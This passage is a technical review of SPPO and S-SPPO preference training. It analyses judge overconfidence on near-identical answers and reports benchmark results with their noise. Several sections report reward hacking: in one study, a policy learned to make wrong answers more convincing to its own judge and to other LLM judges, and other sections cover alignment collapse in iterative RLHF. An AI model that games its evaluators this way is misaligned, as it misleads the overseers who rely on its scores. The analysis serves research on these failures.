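for every answer, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large rewards. An answer's reward therefore depends on which other answers it happened to meet. The average win rate is closely related to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats, and duplicates can change who wins under that rule.

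A single SPPO round has the same weakness because it also sets its targets from average win rates. The favoured paraphrase can therefore gain probability relative to C after one round, even though duplicates do not change the game's equilibrium.

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. In a small case study using a single prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicate answers changed the rewards from this weighted method much less than those from the standard one. But their theory assumes that each person's reward changes only slightly between similar answers. If two answers differ in reward by at most 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model gives a preference between 47.5% and 52.5%. The method therefore addresses the number of duplicates, but a judge that prefers one of two near-identical answers with 95% probability violates its assumption.

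### When the policy learns to fool the judge

In the examples so far, the policy only chooses among answers it already gives. Over several rounds, a real policy can also move towards new kinds of answer that the judge overrates. *RSPO* (2025) points out that SPPO can drift far from its starting model, and that a judge as small as PairRM may be inaccurate on the unfamiliar answers that result. SPPO does little to prevent this drift, because its loss compares each policy with the previous round's policy instead of the original model. The growth in answer length under PairRM may be an example of this drift.

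The most detailed measurements come from a set-up that differs from SPPO in several ways. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged each one correct or incorrect without seeing the true answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had judged correct to those it had judged incorrect.

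After two rounds, the judge passed 94% of answers to the 1,319 test problems, up from 72%, averaged over three runs. The share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When Zhou continued for five rounds, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy showed no clear change.

The judge could have caught most of these errors. When it solved the problems itself without seeing the policy's answers, it was right 93% of the time. The policy did much worse because Zhou deliberately kept its accuracy low by having it answer in a short structured format without reasoning first.

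A control experiment points to the judge as the cause. Zhou kept the algorithm and the data the same but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's pass rate barely moved relative to accuracy. When the judge's verdict was the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points relative to accuracy, which stayed flat.

The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges that were not used in training. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the smallest effect.

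| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, so length did not explain the effect. These answers had a clean structure but contained arithmetic errors.

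Using several judges as the reward did not help either. When judges from all three model families had to accept an answer, the share of wrong answers they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. If other judges share PairRM's blind spots, an SPPO policy could exploit them and still improve on benchmarks scored by a language model.

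Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then pick one that it judged correct. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points with one candidate per problem and by 59 points with 16, yet the selected programs were hardly any better (29% passed the tests, compared with 27%). SPPO also selects the judge's top-ranked sample, but from only five, and it always pairs that sample with a losing one.

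A policy that is wrong more often has more room for this kind of hacking. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the error rate, so it can reach 80 points at 20% accuracy but only 10 at 90%. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason before answering a harder variant of the problems, its initial accuracy was 84% and the gap after self-play was about 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy on which the model started at 89%, the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. The headline result therefore applies to a policy working near the limit of its ability, and a capable model on easy questions would have much less room to mislead its judge.

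The outcome also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, while accuracy did not change significantly. The other two runs showed no inflation.

In this study, the judge scored each answer separately, and its errors came from missing real differences. SPPO has the opposite problem with near-identical answers, where the judge reports a difference that doesn't exist. Neither this study nor the two below isolates that case, but the experiments show how quickly a policy can learn to produce whatever a judge consistently overrates. If a judge's verdicts between near-identical answers follow a consistent pattern, SPPO could learn that pattern in the same way.

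### When the judge changes too

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained also acts as the judge, so an error in one round can make the next round's judge worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this feedback by comparing self-rewarding training with training under a frozen judge.

In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to answer potentially harmful questions safely. The model generated answers and labelled them as safe or unsafe, and GPT-5 provided the reference verdicts. Before training, 84.8% of the model's labels matched GPT-5's. Without intervention, answer quality as measured by GPT-5 rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds of training.

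Zhu and colleagues then flipped a fraction of the correct labels in the first round only. After that round, they continued training in two versions, one in which the current model judged its own new answers and one in which a frozen copy of the original model judged them. Both versions shared the same first update, so any later difference between them came from the judge.

| First-round labels matching GPT-5 | Change in quality in round 1 | Further change by round 3, judge updated | Further change by round 3, judge frozen |
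|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 points | −1.6 points | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| 76.3% | +1.1 points | −7.2 points | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| 72.1% | −0.5 points | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 17.0% | −29.5 points | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

(The round 1 figures come from subtracting the later change from the total change over three rounds.)

At 72.1%, quality fell by only half a point in the first round, and nearly all of the decline came later, through the updated judge. At 76.3%, quality improved in the first round before falling by 7.2 points. A developer who checked only the first round would have missed the problem in both cases.

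Zhu and colleagues attribute the feedback to the policy and the judge sharing parameters. When the labels are reliable, an update that improves the answers tends to improve the judging too. Bad labels can make the update damage the judging, and the damaged judge then produces more bad labels. Their proof covers only a single update, so the evidence that errors build up over several rounds comes from the experiment.

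SPPO corresponds to the version with the frozen judge, since PairRM's parameters never change. This makes this particular kind of feedback less of a concern, but Chen and colleagues' account does not depend on such feedback, because it concerns a judge that is overconfident from the start.

The frozen version also had an advantage that SPPO lacks, because Zhu and colleagues corrupted its labels only once and used the original judge's ordinary labels in later rounds. In SPPO, if PairRM is wrong about near-identical answers, it is wrong in every round. The experiment shows that a frozen judge stops an isolated error from spreading, but it does not test a frozen judge that keeps making the same error, as in the two-paraphrase example. The flipped labels were also random, whereas a judge's real errors may follow a pattern.

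### Reward models retrained on the policy's answers

Many developers keep the judge separate but retrain it from time to time on new comparisons of the policy's answers. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this retraining can lead to a feedback loop, although it should help by training the judge on the kinds of answer it has been overrating.

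Gauthier and colleagues treat training as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's answers. An answer affects the policy's total reward in two ways. It earns a score now, and it changes how the reward model will score answers after retraining. The full gradient of the policy's objective has a term for each effect, but standard training omits the second, which they call the steering term.

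In a simplified version where the reward model learns a score for each answer separately, the steering term adds this correction to an answer's reward:

correction = −( r(y) − U(y) ) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

Here r(y) is the reward model's score, U(y) is the answer's true quality, and ∇r(y) is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates an answer, the correction is negative. A policy that took retraining into account would avoid overrated answers because retraining would soon lower their scores, but one trained in the standard way has no such incentive and keeps producing them.

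When the reward model learns from pairs, the difference between r(y) and U(y) becomes the difference between the predicted and true probability of a win. If the reward model gives one of two equally good answers a 95% chance of winning, this difference is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, as in the two-paraphrase example.

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for what happens when training omits the correction. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces the errors. This reinforcement seems to happen because the reward model has too little capacity, since accurate labels on overrated answers should otherwise make it lower their scores. In small-scale tests, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true quality, and a larger reward model often made standard training work much better.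 A reward model that is too simple may correct one error only by making another.

The evidence for collapse comes mainly from these small tests. In one, the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network learned to score its choices from a sliding window of 50 examples. The standard policy approached the best point and then drifted away, while a policy trained with the correction reached it and stayed there.

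Gauthier and colleagues also tested the correction on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 rounds, retraining only the last layer of the reward model. On 817 TruthfulQA prompts, an independent judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 440 times and the standard policy's 256 times, with 121 ties. However, this version used the true preference labels to calculate the correction, so it had information that the standard policy lacked. A version without that information won 242 times and lost 201 times, with 374 ties. These comparisons suggest the correction helps, but they do not show that the standard policy collapsed, because neither compares it with its starting point.

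SPPO avoids this loop because it never retrains its judge, PairRM, but this also means that new human votes can't correct the judge. If people compared the policy's near-identical answers and split evenly, retraining on their votes would move the judge's probabilities back towards one half.

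## How much degeneration has been observed, and is overconfidence the cause?

SPPO has shown little measurable degeneration. On Llama-3-8B, two benchmark scores fell over three rounds by amounts that chance could explain, while a third rose strongly. On Mistral-7B, all three scores ended above the starting model's. Iterative versions of DPO and IPO degraded more clearly with the same judge, but they use only its choice of winner, not its confidence, so overconfident probabilities can't have caused their decline.

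### Scores by round

Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SPPO, DPO and IPO for three rounds each, and Llama-3-8B with SPPO. Chen and colleagues later tested the released Llama models on more benchmarks.

| Method and model | Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Llama | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.31 | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| SPPO, Llama | Arena-Hard | not given | 31.0 | 30.1 | 29.8 |
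| SPPO, Llama | MT-Bench | not given | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| SPPO, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| SPPO, Mistral | Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| SPPO, Mistral | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |
| DPO, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| DPO, Mistral | MT-Bench | 7.51 | 7.02 | 7.06 | 7.09 |
| IPO, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |

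The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates. The Llama figures come from a newer GPT-4 Turbo evaluator. With the older evaluator, which was used for Mistral, the Llama scores are 22.92, 31.73, 35.15 and 38.77. The Llama scores rise with both evaluators, but the final score differs by six points between them.

Without Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores for the starting Llama model, we can't tell whether SPPO left it worse than it began, or improved it in the first round and then lost a little of the gain. DPO and IPO both finished well above the starting model on AlpacaEval, despite their later declines. The scores Chen and colleagues report for these two methods match those of Wu and colleagues to the second decimal, so both papers are probably reporting the same runs, although Chen and colleagues write that they implemented the methods themselves.

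The MT-Bench decline on Llama is entirely in the second turn of each conversation. First-turn scores rose slightly, from 8.29 to 8.36, while second-turn scores fell from 7.73 to 7.49. Training on single prompts could plausibly weaken a model's handling of follow-up questions. But on Mistral, the second-turn score dropped from 7.25 to 6.79 in the first round and then recovered to 7.34, so the two models show no common pattern.

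### Are the declines larger than the noise?

The Arena-Hard fall from 31.0 to 29.8 is equivalent to six of the 500 prompts changing from a win to a loss. If every prompt gave a plain win or loss, each score would have a standard error (the typical error from testing on a limited set of prompts) of about 2.1 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have one of about 2.9. The real standard error of the difference is probably smaller, because some verdicts are ties and both models answer the same prompts, but even half of 2.9 would exceed the 1.2-point drop.

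The fall of 0.08 on MT-Bench is equivalent to 13 of the 160 graded answers each losing a point. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-7B with SPPO for three rounds and repeated the training with four random seeds. The final MT-Bench scores had a standard deviation of 0.07, so two runs with identical settings could easily differ by 0.1. The choice of questions also adds error. If the standard deviation across questions is 2 points, the average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.2.

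The order of the scores is a little more suggestive of a decline than their size. With no real trend, three scores would be in descending order one time in six, and on two independent benchmarks one time in 36. But the table has six SPPO series, and the other four rise from round to round. The chance of finding two declines somewhere among the six is higher than one in 36.

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, which gives a win rate a standard error of at most about 1.8 points. Treating the length-controlled figures as simple proportions, which is only roughly right, gives these comparisons:

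| Change in length-controlled win rate | Size in points | Multiple of its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO on Llama, rounds 1 to 3 | +9.1 | 3.7 |
| IPO on Mistral, rounds 1 to 3 | −3.7 | 1.8 |
| DPO on Mistral, rounds 2 to 3 | −1.9 | 0.9 |

SPPO's gain is therefore much better established than any of its declines. IPO's decline is probably real, and DPO's could easily be chance.

The Arena-Hard result is a change of six prompts in 500, which is too small to be the "severe performance collapse" that Chen and colleagues call it. In the driving experiment by Li and colleagues, by contrast, nearly every output turned into repetitions of one fragment. Llama's refusal rate fell by more than half in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

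### The clearest decline is in mathematics

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran, combines six tests with known answers, so its scores don't depend on a language model's taste. One of the six is the GSM8K mathematics set. Wu and colleagues report these percentages:

| Method and model | Average, start | Average, round 3 | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | GSM8K, round 3 |
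|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Mistral | 65.7 | 64.5 | 41.9 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 |
| IPO, Mistral | 65.7 | 64.7 | 41.9 | 43.8 | 39.2 | 37.5 |
| SPPO, Mistral | 65.7 | 66.4 | 41.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
| SPPO, Llama | 68.4 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 74.9 |

The DPO model solved about 100 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems after its third round than before it. This drop is roughly four standard errors, more than any other decline in these runs. It accounts for the entire fall in DPO's average, because the average of the other five tests rose from 70.5 to 71.0. The model that Snorkel trained with three rounds of DPO and PairRM scored 36.8% on GSM8K, which is also below the starting model's score. Because the marking is automatic, some of the loss may reflect changes in how the models set out their answers.

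SPPO showed little of this. Its average on Mistral peaked at 66.75 in round two and fell to 66.40 in round three, while on Llama it rose every round. Wu and colleagues suggest that the declines after the first or second round on Mistral may be an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability that comes with training a model to match preferences.

The experiments by Yao and colleagues also suggest that further training in general can lower performance. Their starting Mistral model scored 7.41 on MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4o. SPPO lowered the score to 7.28 and DPO to 7.08. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers in UltraFeedback lowered it most, to 6.71. That method uses no losing answers or win rates, so a confident margin between similar answers cannot have caused the drop.

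These results may not carry over fully to the original SPPO runs, because Yao and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and a learning rate 100 times higher. Their AlpacaEval-style test also reveals little about small changes, because its baseline is text-davinci-003, a much older model that even the starting Mistral beats more than 90% of the time.

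Small changes in GSM8K scores also depend on the testing procedure. Wu and colleagues found that the third-round Llama model scored one point below its starting model. Chen and colleagues, apparently testing the same released model, measured 78.2%, 1.8 points above the starting model. The two measurements of the trained model differ by 3.3 points, which is more than any of SPPO's declines on this test.

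### Longer answers

Answer length is the clearest sign of reward hacking in these runs. IPO's answers reached 2,760 characters by round three, 65% longer than the starting model's, and PairRM preferred each round's model to the last even as the length-controlled win rate under GPT-4 fell. (The text of the SPPO paper gives IPO 2,654 characters and a win rate of 25.45%, which match no row of its own results table.)

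Length explains less about DPO. In round three, its answers averaged 2,189 characters, close to SPPO's 2,163, but its length-controlled win rate was six points lower.

SPPO's answers also got longer, and this produced some of its apparent improvement on Mistral. Over three rounds, its ordinary AlpacaEval win rate rose by 16.3 points, while its length-controlled win rate rose by 11.4, a 30% smaller gain. On Llama, where answers grew by only 9%, the length-controlled gain was 8% smaller than the ordinary one.

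Sample responses to two prompts in the SPPO paper's appendix show what the extra text can look like. When asked who a soap-opera character is, the starting Mistral model lists the actors who have played the part. The third-round model gives the same list, then goes through the actors again with vague remarks about the character's complexity. The other prompt asks how two people in a dialogue are related. The first- and second-round models correctly answer in two sentences that they are father and child. The third-round model first says they are unrelated and reaches the right answer only after a long, contradictory explanation. These responses look like early degeneration, but two examples are too few to establish how common it is.

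Wu and colleagues nevertheless argue that SPPO did not over-optimise against PairRM. They base this on a test in which each model wrote 16 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt and PairRM picked one.

| Model | Ordinary win rate | Win rate with PairRM's picks | Ordinary length | Length of PairRM's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 17.11 | 22.45 | 1,676 | 1,529 |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39 | 29.97 | 2,736 | 2,616 |
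| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 28.71 | 1,855 | 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 31.23 | 2,019 | 2,035 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 2,163 | 2,174 |

(Win rates are length-controlled, and lengths are in characters.)

Using PairRM to pick answers still improved results after three rounds of SPPO, which would be surprising if the policy had learned only to exploit PairRM's errors. The gain was 3.6 points, down from 5.3 before training. Snorkel's model gained about as much from this selection as SPPO's did, despite its very long answers, so such a gain does not rule out learned padding.

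The test also can't detect the fault that Chen and colleagues describe. If several of the 16 answers are near-identical and PairRM arbitrarily prefers one, selecting it does no harm because the others are equally good. The same arbitrary preference does affect SPPO, because SPPO trains the policy to produce the preferred answer more often.

Before training, PairRM's picks were 9% shorter than the model's usual answers, and for the SPPO models, its picks were about as long as their usual answers. A judge that simply preferred longer answers should have picked longer ones. PairRM's bias may therefore be weaker than Wu and colleagues suggest, or may appear only with certain kinds of answer. IPO's loss could also have contributed to the growth in length.

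### Weak regularisation

*RSPO* contains the most useful replication of SPPO, because it continues training Mistral for nine rounds. With the default settings, the round-three model was again the best. Its length-controlled win rate was 29.17%, close to the original 28.53%, and performance declined in later rounds. *RSPO* attributes this to over-optimisation, since SPPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

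Adding such a penalty raised the third-round win rate to 35.44%. The judge was still PairRM, no better calibrated, so a large improvement was possible without correcting its confidence. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because its strength was tuned while SPPO kept its default settings.

This result does not rule out overconfidence as a cause. A penalty on drift limits the damage from any error the judge makes, including confident verdicts on near-identical answers, so its benefit does not show which error was harming the policy.

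The same experiments also measured diversity with self-BLEU, which compares the wording of 16 answers to the same prompt. A higher score means more repetition between them. SPPO's score rose from 0.751 in round one to 0.754 in round two and 0.758 in round three, so its answers became only slightly more alike. With the penalty, the third-round score was 0.714.

An overconfident judge should do more harm as the policy narrows, but there is little sign of narrowing in the first three rounds. However, self-BLEU measures shared wording rather than meaning, so answers could become more alike in content without changing the score much.

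### Hard prompts

Another possible cause of the degeneration is the prompts. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and measured its difficulty by the answers' average score from the Skywork reward model, with lower averages indicating harder prompts. When they sorted a sample of prompts into four difficulty levels, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed in more than 85% of cases.

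They then trained models with a single round of DPO, on either the hardest quarter of the prompts or an equal number drawn at random from the rest. The figures below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and those for the easier prompts are averages over three runs.

| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
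| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts helped all three models, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier ones did. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on all of them, by 4.5 points for Tulu and 2.2 for Mistral. A random 30% did slightly worse than the full set, so the benefit came from choosing easy prompts, not from using fewer.

Xiao and colleagues checked whether poor winning answers were the cause. For the hard prompts, they took the best of 20 samples instead of five, or used answers from the much larger Llama-3-70B. Neither change improved on ordinary training with the full set. They conclude that some prompts are too hard for the model to learn from.

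But prompt difficulty is a weak explanation for SPPO's declines. The gap almost disappeared with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the Llama model whose Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores slipped. To explain a downward trend, prompts would also have to get harder each round, and there is no evidence that the later portions of UltraFeedback were harder. The study used DPO for one round with a different judge, so it doesn't test SPPO directly.

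Its results may even be slight evidence that near-ties are not a major source of harm. A model is more likely to produce five good answers that differ little in quality when the prompt is easy. DPO gives such pairs the same weight as any others at the start of training, yet the easiest prompts gave the best results. This evidence is indirect, because Xiao and colleagues did not measure how similar the answers were, and a hard prompt can produce five equally bad answers.

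### What links overconfidence to the declines?

Chen and colleagues attribute SPPO's declines to PairRM's wide margins on similar answers, but their plot of similarity against margin does not measure model quality. Even if every confident verdict in the plot were wrong, those pairs might be too rare to change a benchmark score, or their effects might cancel out.

If similar pairs caused the decline, models trained on more of them should do worse. SPPO used the same judge, prompts and selection rule on both models, yet Mistral's Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores rose from round one to round three. Overconfidence could still explain the difference if Llama's answers were more alike, but nobody has shown that they were. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the share of similar pairs was higher for Llama than for Mistral, or how it changed between rounds.

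The experiments discussed here also cover a narrow set of models, all released in 2023 or 2024 with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The SPPO scores for Llama come from one released model per round, without repeated training runs. A stronger policy might make fewer mistakes and so produce more near-identical answers, which would make the problem worse. Or it might be less sensitive to noisy training pairs, just as Llama-3.1 was less sensitive to hard prompts.

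A direct test would change only how the policy learns from similar pairs. S-SPPO comes closer to such a test than the plot does, because it shrinks the margins on those pairs before training.

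## Does treating similar answers as near-ties fix the problem?

Treating similar answers as near-ties probably helps a little. Chen and colleagues' method, S-SPPO, shrinks the judge's margins when the winning and losing answers are similar. After three rounds, it beats SPPO on every benchmark they report. But most of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the experiments don't show that the gains come from removing false wins between near-identical answers.

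### Shrinking the margin

An encoder turns the winner and the loser into embeddings. Their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero, is S. S-SPPO then replaces each answer's win rate with

P̂c(y) = ½ + (1 − S) · (P̂(y) − ½)

Chen and colleagues call this semantic gating. The squared-error loss stays the same, but the target for the log-ratio becomes η · (1 − S) · (P̂(y) − ½). At a similarity of S = 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52, and the target falls from 400 to 20.

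A smaller target can also restrain the policy. In the earlier 200-token example, the loss never stopped pushing the policy because the target of 400 was out of reach. With a reachable target of 20, the loss would push the policy back if it overshot.

In their summary for the ICML website, Chen and colleagues say the method forces a tie between answers with identical meaning. The formula does that only when S is exactly 1, and paraphrases usually score a little lower. In the earlier example, the judge gave one of two paraphrases a 95% chance of winning. With S = 0.95, the gate reduces this to about 52%, which makes the takeover 20 times slower but doesn't prevent it. At η = 1, the favoured wording's share after three rounds would be 52% instead of 79%, but it would still reach 90% after 100 rounds.

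The gate also weakens correct verdicts. If 90% of people prefer one answer and the two have a similarity of 0.5, the gate lowers a correct win rate of 0.9 to 0.7. Nobody fits the gate to human votes, so it isn't calibration in the usual sense, and it would make a perfectly calibrated judge underconfident.

### Three versions of the gate

The formula above is a shortcut. An answer's win rate depends on all five samples, but S compares only the winner and the loser. Chen and colleagues also give a general formula, which replaces S with the answer's average similarity to the other four samples. Their proofs use yet another version, which shrinks each comparison separately before averaging:

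Pc(y ≻ y′) = ½ + (1 − S(y, y′)) · (P(y ≻ y′) − ½)

The versions can give very different targets. Suppose four samples are paraphrases of a correct answer, with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the fifth is a wrong answer with a similarity of 0.2 to all of them. An overconfident judge ranks the five strictly and is certain of every verdict. At η = 1000, the targets are:

| Answer | SPPO | Shortcut | Average similarity | Each comparison gated | SPPO with a calibrated judge |
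|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st paraphrase | +400 | +320 | +95 | +95 | +100 |
| 2nd paraphrase | +200 | +160 | +48 | +85 | +100 |
| 3rd paraphrase | 0 | 0 | 0 | +75 | +100 |
| 4th paraphrase | −200 | −160 | −48 | +65 | +100 |
| Wrong answer | −400 | −320 | −320 | −320 | −400 |

Gating each comparison gives results close to a calibrated judge's. The shortcut Chen and colleagues used in training hardly changes SPPO's targets. Three of the first paraphrase's four wins are over other paraphrases, but the shortcut compares it only with the wrong answer, so its target stays at +320.

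The shortcut works much better when all five samples are paraphrases. The winner and loser are then similar too, and their targets shrink to +20 and −20.

Chen and colleagues chose the shortcut because computing every similarity could take a lot of compute with many samples. But five samples make only ten pairs, and encoding the winners and losers added about five seconds to a 66-minute round. The version in the proofs therefore looks practical, and it seems a better choice than the shortcut.

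### Pushing hidden states apart

Gating leaves many pairs with targets close to zero. Chen and colleagues worry that the policy could then stop distinguishing between answers internally, which they call manifold collapse. To prevent this, they add a second term to the loss:

λ · h(y⁺) · h(y⁻)

Here h is the policy's final hidden state for an answer, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine similarity of the two states. Lowering this similarity pushes the states apart, which is why they call the term latent repulsion. The constant λ sets the term's strength, and they use λ = 1.

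A round of S-SPPO is the same as a round of SPPO until PairRM has picked a winner and a loser. The encoder then measures how similar the two answers are, and the gate shrinks both win rates towards one half. Training fits the policy's log-ratios to these new targets while the repulsion term pushes the two hidden states apart.

The two parts of the loss, as printed, have very different scales. With a target of 400, the squared error starts at 160,000, while the repulsion term ranges only from −1 to 1. Moving the winner's log-ratio by 0.0025 lowers the squared error by about 2, which is the full width of the repulsion term's range. Even when the gate has cut the target to 20, a move of 0.05 has the same effect. Unless the code rescales one of the terms, repulsion should have almost no influence except on pairs with a similarity very close to 1.

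It is also unclear whether the repulsion term is needed. Chen and colleagues don't report measuring manifold collapse, with or without it, and it isn't obvious that a model should represent two answers differently if they mean the same thing. Repulsion makes final hidden states less similar, which might still have helped with likelihood displacement, but this similarity did not predict displacement in tests by Razin and colleagues.

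### Results after three rounds

Chen and colleagues trained the same two models as Wu and colleagues, with the same prompts and judge. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model and benchmark | SPPO, round 3 | S-SPPO, round 1 | S-SPPO, round 2 | S-SPPO, round 3 | Gain over SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval (newer evaluator) | 44.79 | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 | +2.67 |
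| Llama, AlpacaEval (older evaluator) | 38.77 | 31.33 | 37.07 | 40.95 | +2.18 |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 29.8 | 30.0 | 30.6 | 31.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama, MT-Bench | 7.93 | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 | +0.29 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval (newer evaluator) | 34.90 | 28.34 | 34.89 | 36.13 | +1.23 |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval (older evaluator) | 28.53 | 24.28 | 28.22 | 30.84 | +2.31 |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 23.3 | 21.5 | 21.8 | 23.9 | +0.6 |
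| Mistral, MT-Bench | 7.59 | 7.55 | 7.55 | 7.66 | +0.07 |

S-SPPO finishes ahead of SPPO in every row, and Llama's Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores never fall between S-SPPO rounds. But Llama's final Arena-Hard score of 31.5 is only half a point above the 31.0 it reached after one round of SPPO, so stopping SPPO there would have worked almost as well on that benchmark.

Chen and colleagues describe S-SPPO as better than SPPO in every round. In round one it actually scored lower in four of these eight rows: Llama on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval with the older evaluator, and Mistral on AlpacaEval with both. (They also say that S-SPPO doubles Mistral's length-controlled win rate, but they start from 14.72%, which is the ordinary win rate. The length-controlled figure before training was 17.11%.)

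Each gain is small compared with the error from testing on a limited set of prompts. *ConfPO* (2025), a paper on a different preference-optimisation method, reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points for an AlpacaEval win rate of 16%, which matches the usual formula for a proportion. By the same formula, the difference between two independent scores at S-SPPO's level has a standard error of about 2.5 points, close to the largest gain in the table. On Arena-Hard, *ConfPO* reports a 95% interval of 9.4 to 11.7 around a score of 10.4, and scores near 30 should vary more. As in the earlier comparisons, the real errors are probably somewhat smaller.

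The gains in all eight rows come from only two S-SPPO models, one for each starting model, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs, and if a run happened to produce a slightly better Llama model, all four Llama rows would improve together. The MT-Bench gain on Llama is the hardest to explain this way, because it is much larger than the variation in scores when Yao and colleagues repeated SPPO training, though they used Mistral and different settings.

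Chen and colleagues did not retrain SPPO either. They used published scores where these existed and tested the released models otherwise, so the reported gain includes the effect of any difference between the two teams' training software. How the answers are generated also affects the comparison. New answers that they generated from the released Mistral model averaged 2,294 characters, compared with 2,163 in the published results. The rows with the newer evaluator are fairer because Chen and colleagues generated the answers for both methods. In those rows, the gain on Mistral is about half the gain with the older evaluator.

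Longer answers may explain part of the gain on Llama, where S-SPPO's answers averaged 2,287 characters and SPPO's 2,128. With the newer evaluator, the ordinary win rate rose by 5.35 points, twice the length-controlled gain. The correction for length is also imperfect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct varied from 23% to 29% when the instructions asked for different lengths. On Mistral, the two methods' answers differed in length by only about 1%, so length is unlikely to matter much there.

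In every round, Chen and colleagues also used PairRM to select a checkpoint, keeping the one with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. This could favour a policy that exploits PairRM's errors. They list 18 passes over the data but report 16 minutes of optimisation, which seems too short for 18 passes on eight H100 GPUs. They probably stopped early, as Wu and colleagues did, and had few checkpoints to choose from.

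### Which part helps?

Chen and colleagues trained Llama with each component on its own. These are length-controlled win rates with the newer evaluator:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Gating only | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
| Repulsion only | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
| Both | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

After three rounds, gating alone adds 1.4 points, repulsion alone adds 0.4, and the two together add 2.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that both are essential, but with only one run each, differences this small aren't enough to establish that.

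The scale of the repulsion term makes the table harder to interpret. If the term has almost no influence, the "repulsion only" model is close to a retrained SPPO, and the "gating only" and "both" models are two runs of the same method that differ by 1.3 points by chance. Gating would then add about 1.8 points on average. If the 1.3-point difference instead comes from repulsion, the code probably gives the term more weight than the printed formula does.

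Results with other encoders suggest that the overall gain didn't come from one lucky run. The final score was 47.7 with jina-embeddings-v3, 46.9 with nomic-embed-text-v1.5 and 47.5 with the default all-MiniLM-L6-v2, all at least two points above SPPO. But all three scores are compared with the same single SPPO model, which another team trained, so a difference between the two teams' software could still explain the gain.

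These runs also suggest that the choice of encoder matters little. This is useful because the default encoder's length limit could make two long answers look nearly identical if they share an opening but reach different conclusions.

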